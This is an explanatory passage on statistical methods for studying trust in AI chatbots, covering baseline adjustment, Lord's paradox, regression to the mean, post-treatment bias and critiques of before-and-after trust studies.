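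A difference of 0.6 points in average baseline trust raises doubt about whether users were randomly assigned to the chatbots. If individual baselines have a standard deviation of 0.8 and each chatbot has 100 users, the difference between the group averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.11 under random assignment, so a difference of 0.6 would almost never occur by chance. With 20 users each, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 50.

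Checking the baseline is particularly useful when random assignment has not gone as planned. In *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026), software randomly assigned people to a responsive robot or a control condition when they signed up. Some never came, and the researchers gave their replacements the next free session instead of assigning them at random. The researchers therefore compared the two groups on age, gender, experience with robots and negative attitudes towards robots, among other things, and found them similar.

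In a small study, a difference in baseline trust can matter without being statistically significant. With 20 people per group, a baseline difference of 0.4 points would not be significant, but if final trust rises by 0.5 points for each point of baseline trust, it would shift the final comparison by 0.2 points. It is better to plan the adjustment in advance and make it whether or not the baseline difference is significant.

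### When the groups already exist

Now suppose that X's users live in one country and Y's in another. The slope of 0.5 comes from comparing people within each country, so it does not show how much a difference in baseline trust between the countries would affect ratings of the same chatbot. The verdict on X and Y depends on the size of that effect.

| Why X's country has the higher baseline | Difference if both countries used the same chatbot | Verdict |
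|---|---|---|
| People there give higher ratings to everything | 0.6 | Y is ahead by 0.3 |
| Good news about AI has raised trust there, and half the effect will fade | 0.3 | Neither is ahead |
| People there think of translation apps when asked about "AI", while people in Y's country think of weapons, but both regard chatbots alike | 0 | X is ahead by 0.3 |

The trust scores, baselines and slope are identical in all three cases, so the correct verdict cannot be calculated from them. Adjusting for income or age helps only if those explain the difference. Adjusting for country itself is impossible, because everyone in one country used X and everyone in the other used Y.

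Adjusting for general trust can also mislead when users choose their own chatbot. Someone who has used X for a year may trust AI because X has served them well. If X raised its users' general trust from 3.2 to 3.8, and X's higher score is part of the same effect, the adjustment removes some of what the researcher wants to measure.

Random error in the baseline also affects the adjustment. Tennant and colleagues simulated Lord's students so that the correct difference between boys and girls of equal September weight was 6 kg. Comparing change scores gave an estimate of 0 kg. Adjusting for September weight gave 6 kg when the weights were exact, but 7.8 kg when they contained random error. Averaging two September measurements reduced that estimate to 7.0 kg.

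The same can happen with trust. Suppose the researchers measured general trust in AI with a single question whose consistency is .60. Random error flattens the slope, so the slope for true general trust would be 0.5 ÷ .60, or 0.83. If the two countries' true averages differ by 0.6, the right deduction is 0.50 rather than 0.30, which would put Y ahead by 0.2 points. With a consistency of .90, Y would be ahead by only 0.03. But as Van Breukelen points out, this correction depends on an assumption about the true baseline difference between the groups, which is part of what is in doubt.

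Neither method is guaranteed to give the right answer for existing groups, and methodologists disagree about which is worse. Tennant and colleagues are more critical of change scores, which can point in the wrong direction when the groups' baselines differ. Van Breukelen considers covariate adjustment especially questionable, though change scores also require the strong assumption that both groups would have changed equally without the treatment.

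The methods also conflict in real data. Van Breukelen reanalysed a trial in Dutch primary schools that sent some children tailored letters against smoking. Although the researchers had assigned whole schools at random, fewer children in the letter group smoked at the start. Five months later, adjusting for the baseline suggested that the letters had worked, while change scores suggested no effect. After another four months, adjustment showed no effect, while change scores suggested that smoking had increased more in the letter group. Allowing for similarities between children at the same school weakened the conflict at five months but did not entirely remove the disagreement between the methods.

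A researcher who needs to compare X and Y should randomly assign people in each country to one of the two chatbots. If that is impossible, measuring baseline trust several times over a few months would at least show whether trust in the two countries was moving in parallel before people used the chatbots.

### Regression to the mean

The drift that explains Lord's paradox is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of people with an extreme score on one occasion to score closer to the average on another. It occurs whenever two measurements do not correlate perfectly. Some people score very low partly because they are in a bad mood or misread a question, which is unlikely to happen again the next time.

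Suppose general trust in AI averages 3.5, and people's answers a month apart have the same spread and correlate at .60. The expected second score is:

3.5 + .60 × (first score − 3.5)

People who score 2.0 the first time will average 2.6 the second time, and people who score 5.0 will average 4.4, even if nothing has happened in between. A company that recruits only people who score 2.0, lets them use its chatbot for a month and asks again could therefore advertise that the chatbot raised sceptics' trust by 0.6 points, even if it had no effect.

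In an unselected sample, the average does not drift, but the people who trusted AI least can still falsely appear to have gained the most trust. With the same correlation of .60, baseline trust will correlate at about −.45 with the change in trust.

The average that people drift towards depends on which group they are counted in. *Scientific Misunderstanding* makes this point with Lord's students, where the same young man may be light for a male student but heavy for a student in general. In the chatbot example, a baseline of 3.5 should drift up if it comes from one of X's users and down if it comes from one of Y's. Among all users together, it is exactly average and should not drift.

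A control group accounts for regression to the mean, because its members' ratings drift too. *Just the facts* included only people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or more out of 100, so their ratings could be expected to fall somewhat anyway. In the second study, belief fell by 14.6 points among those who discussed the theory with an AI and by 1.4 points among those who discussed an unrelated topic. Regression to the mean therefore explains at most about a tenth of the drop.

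### Finding out whom a feature affects

To learn whether a chatbot wins over sceptics, researchers have to use baseline trust as a moderator, which means comparing the chatbot's effect at different levels of baseline trust. Suppose they assigned X and Y at random, and the two chatbots differ only in that Y shows its sources. In the original example, the slope was 0.5 for both, so people trusted the chatbots equally at every level of baseline trust. Now suppose the slope is 0.8 for X and 0.2 for Y, with the same averages as before.

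| General trust in AI | Expected trust in X | Expected trust in Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.96 | 3.56 | Y by 0.6 |
| 3.5 | 3.76 | 3.76 | Neither |
| 4.5 | 4.56 | 3.96 | X by 0.6 |

Showing sources raises trust among wary people and lowers it among enthusiasts, but an analysis that assumes a single slope for baseline trust would find no difference between the chatbots. The designers might want both effects, or only the increase among wary people.

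In the conspiracy studies, by contrast, distrust of AI weakened the effect without reversing it. Before random assignment, participants rated their agreement with "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. *Just the facts* combines three experiments with 2,594 people in total. For each extra point of trust, the conversation reduced belief in the conspiracy theory by a further 2.1 points. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than similar people in the control group.

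### Trust measured after exposure

To adjust for baseline trust, researchers need to measure general trust before participants use the system. If they ask afterwards, participants' experience with the system may already have changed their answers.

Suppose the researchers randomly assigned people to X and Y, and both groups would have averaged 3.5 for general trust in AI if asked beforehand. X is the better chatbot. Its users finish with 4.0 for trust in X and, because they had a good experience, 3.8 for trust in AI in general. Y's users finish with 3.7 for trust in Y and 3.2 for trust in AI in general. These are the same figures as before, but now the raw difference of 0.3 is the true effect of using X instead of Y. Adjusting for general trust measured at the end would remove it.

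Adjusting for general trust measured after use also compares people who may have started with different levels of trust. Someone who rates their general trust at 3.5 after using X may have started out sceptical and become more trusting, while someone who gives the same rating after using Y may have started with high trust and lost some of it. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing such people does not generally show the effect of the treatment (here, the system used), unless the treatment leaves the adjusted variable (here, general trust) unchanged.

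Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that researchers often distort randomized experiments this way without noticing. Excluding people for something they did after the treatment can also distort an experiment. This may have happened in the loan, X-ray and chemical plant experiments, because only people who received the wrong recommendation could be excluded for following it.

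The problem also affects moderators. *Just the facts* reports that the conversations changed beliefs more among people who scored high on open-minded thinking. But participants answered the open-mindedness questions roughly 12 days after the conversation, and those who had changed their minds might have described themselves as more open-minded as a result. The treatment and control groups had almost the same average score, which makes this explanation less likely.

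Asking baseline questions before the treatment may influence how people respond to it. In *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023) analyse the trade-off between asking before and asking after, and include a design that randomly assigns participants to one or the other. They show how to calculate the range of effects that each design leaves possible. Baseline questions should also come before participants learn which system they will use, because someone who expects an "advanced" chatbot may already feel better about AI.

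### A before-and-after study of an adjustable chatbot

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene and colleagues had 60 people talk to a chatbot about a stressful deadline, a strange nightmare and a difficult team project. Participants used eight sliders to adjust its personality, for example how polite or energetic it was. Before the study, they rated 17 statements about AI systems in general, such as "AI systems work reliably", and averaged 3.57 out of 5. Afterwards, they rated their trust in this chatbot at 3.85.

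The 0.28-point difference has a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.40, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues conclude that using the chatbot increased trust. They attribute the increase to how well the chatbot worked and how human it seemed.

But the result shows only that participants rated this chatbot more favourably than AI systems in general. They rated AI in general only once, and they didn't rate the chatbot before using it, so they might have given it 3.85 on first impression.

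The whole difference could come from the change in what participants were rating, from AI systems in general to one chatbot. "AI systems" may include self-driving cars and facial recognition, while the chatbot only had to discuss topics such as a dream about a giant talking sandwich. Agreeing with the baseline statement that AI systems are prone to occasional errors also lowers the trust score. Almost anyone would agree with that statement about AI as a whole, but a participant may not have noticed any errors in three short conversations with the chatbot.

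Two of the 17 statements are about familiarity and experience with similar systems. An increase of one point on both would account for 0.12 of the 0.28 points, even if trust stayed the same.

Even if trust rose, the study could not show that the sliders were responsible, because every participant had them. People might have liked the same chatbot just as much with a fixed personality. Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the average difference, since the researchers did not select people with low trust. But they did exclude 17 of the 77 participants, eight for failing an effort check and nine for missing data. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to put in little effort or leave questions blank, the remaining participants would seem more trusting than the full group.

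A control group would solve most of these problems. The researchers could randomly give half the participants a version without sliders and compare the two groups' trust in the chatbot, using general trust in AI as a covariate. Judging by the published figures, general trust and trust in the chatbot correlated at about .64, so adjusting for the baseline would reduce the number of participants needed by about 40%.

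*Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from trust scores taken before and after an experiment with a driving assistant. Trust rose from 50.7 to 60.0 among 45 people, which the article presents as evidence that the system had a positive influence. The analysis compares participants only with their own earlier scores, so it cannot show whether the rise came from this particular assistant, from spending time with any assistant, or from answering the same questions twice.

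### What trust in people adds

General trust in AI does not always explain a low score. Suppose Dina and Emil both rate their trust in AI in general at 2.0, then rate their trust in chatbot Y at 2.5. With a slope of 0.5, their expected rating of Y is 3.7 − 0.5 × 1.2, or 3.1, so both rate it 0.6 points lower than expected. An analysis that adjusts only for trust in AI treats them as identical.

But Dina rated her trust in other people at 1.5, while Emil rated his at 4.5. Dina trusts hardly anyone, so she would probably give a human adviser a low score too. Emil is wary of AI in particular. If Y's makers let users talk to a person, that might help Emil but would probably do little for Dina.

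The table gives the most likely reading of a low score for each combination of baselines, and a way to check it.

| Trust in people | Trust in AI | Likely reading of a low score | Follow-up check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The person is wary of everyone, or gives low ratings to everything | Have them rate a human adviser on the same task |
| High | Low | The person objects to AI, whatever this system does | See whether their trust rises when the same advice comes from a person |
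| Low | High | The system lacks the accuracy or neutrality they expect of machines | Look for errors or signs of bias in the answers they saw, and ask how far they trust the company |
| High | High | Something is wrong with this system | Test its accuracy on their questions, and ask similar people to rate another system |

If someone who started with low trust in both people and AI trusts the system, that trust is probably a response to something the system did. A high score from someone who started with high trust in both is weak evidence about the system, so it helps to check whether that person notices its mistakes.

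These readings are starting points for an investigation. The third depends partly on the content moderation study that Penn State describes, whose results may not apply to other tasks. The row a person falls into depends on which people they are asked to rate at baseline. In Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas' study, students gave adults an average trust rating of 3.67 and priests 2.47.

A *median split* divides each baseline at its median, the score that separates the lower half of the sample from the upper half. Splitting both baselines turns the table into four types of people, but it loses information. If the median is 3.5, people with scores of 3.6 and 5.0 are treated as the same, and people with 3.4 and 3.6 as different. The median also depends on the sample. If the medians are close to the averages in the chatbot example, a person who scores 3.5 for trust in AI has "low trust" among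 X's users and "high trust" among Y's.

Random error will also put many people in the wrong category. If scores follow a bell curve and a baseline has a consistency of .60, about 22% of people will fall on the wrong side of the median. With two such baselines, about 39% will be placed in the wrong group out of the four. Even if both baselines have a consistency of .90, about 19% will be misplaced.

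The groups will also differ in size, because the two baselines are modestly correlated. With a correlation of .20, within the range reported in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, about 28% of people would be above both medians and 28% below both, leaving 22% in each of the mixed groups. The human baseline adds most for the mixed groups, but random error would put some people in them who belong elsewhere.

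Some researchers estimate the groups from the data instead. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* identified six profiles of trust in generative AI. The largest, with 53.7% of the sample, combined high trust with low perceived risk. The two distrustful profiles together made up only 12%, whereas a median split would have labelled half the sample "low trust".

For most studies, it is better to keep both baselines as continuous scores and analyze them together. If the effect of one may depend on the other, the researcher can add their product to the model and report the expected trust in the system at a few combinations, such as 2 for people and 4 for AI. These combinations can match the rows of the table without assigning participants to types.
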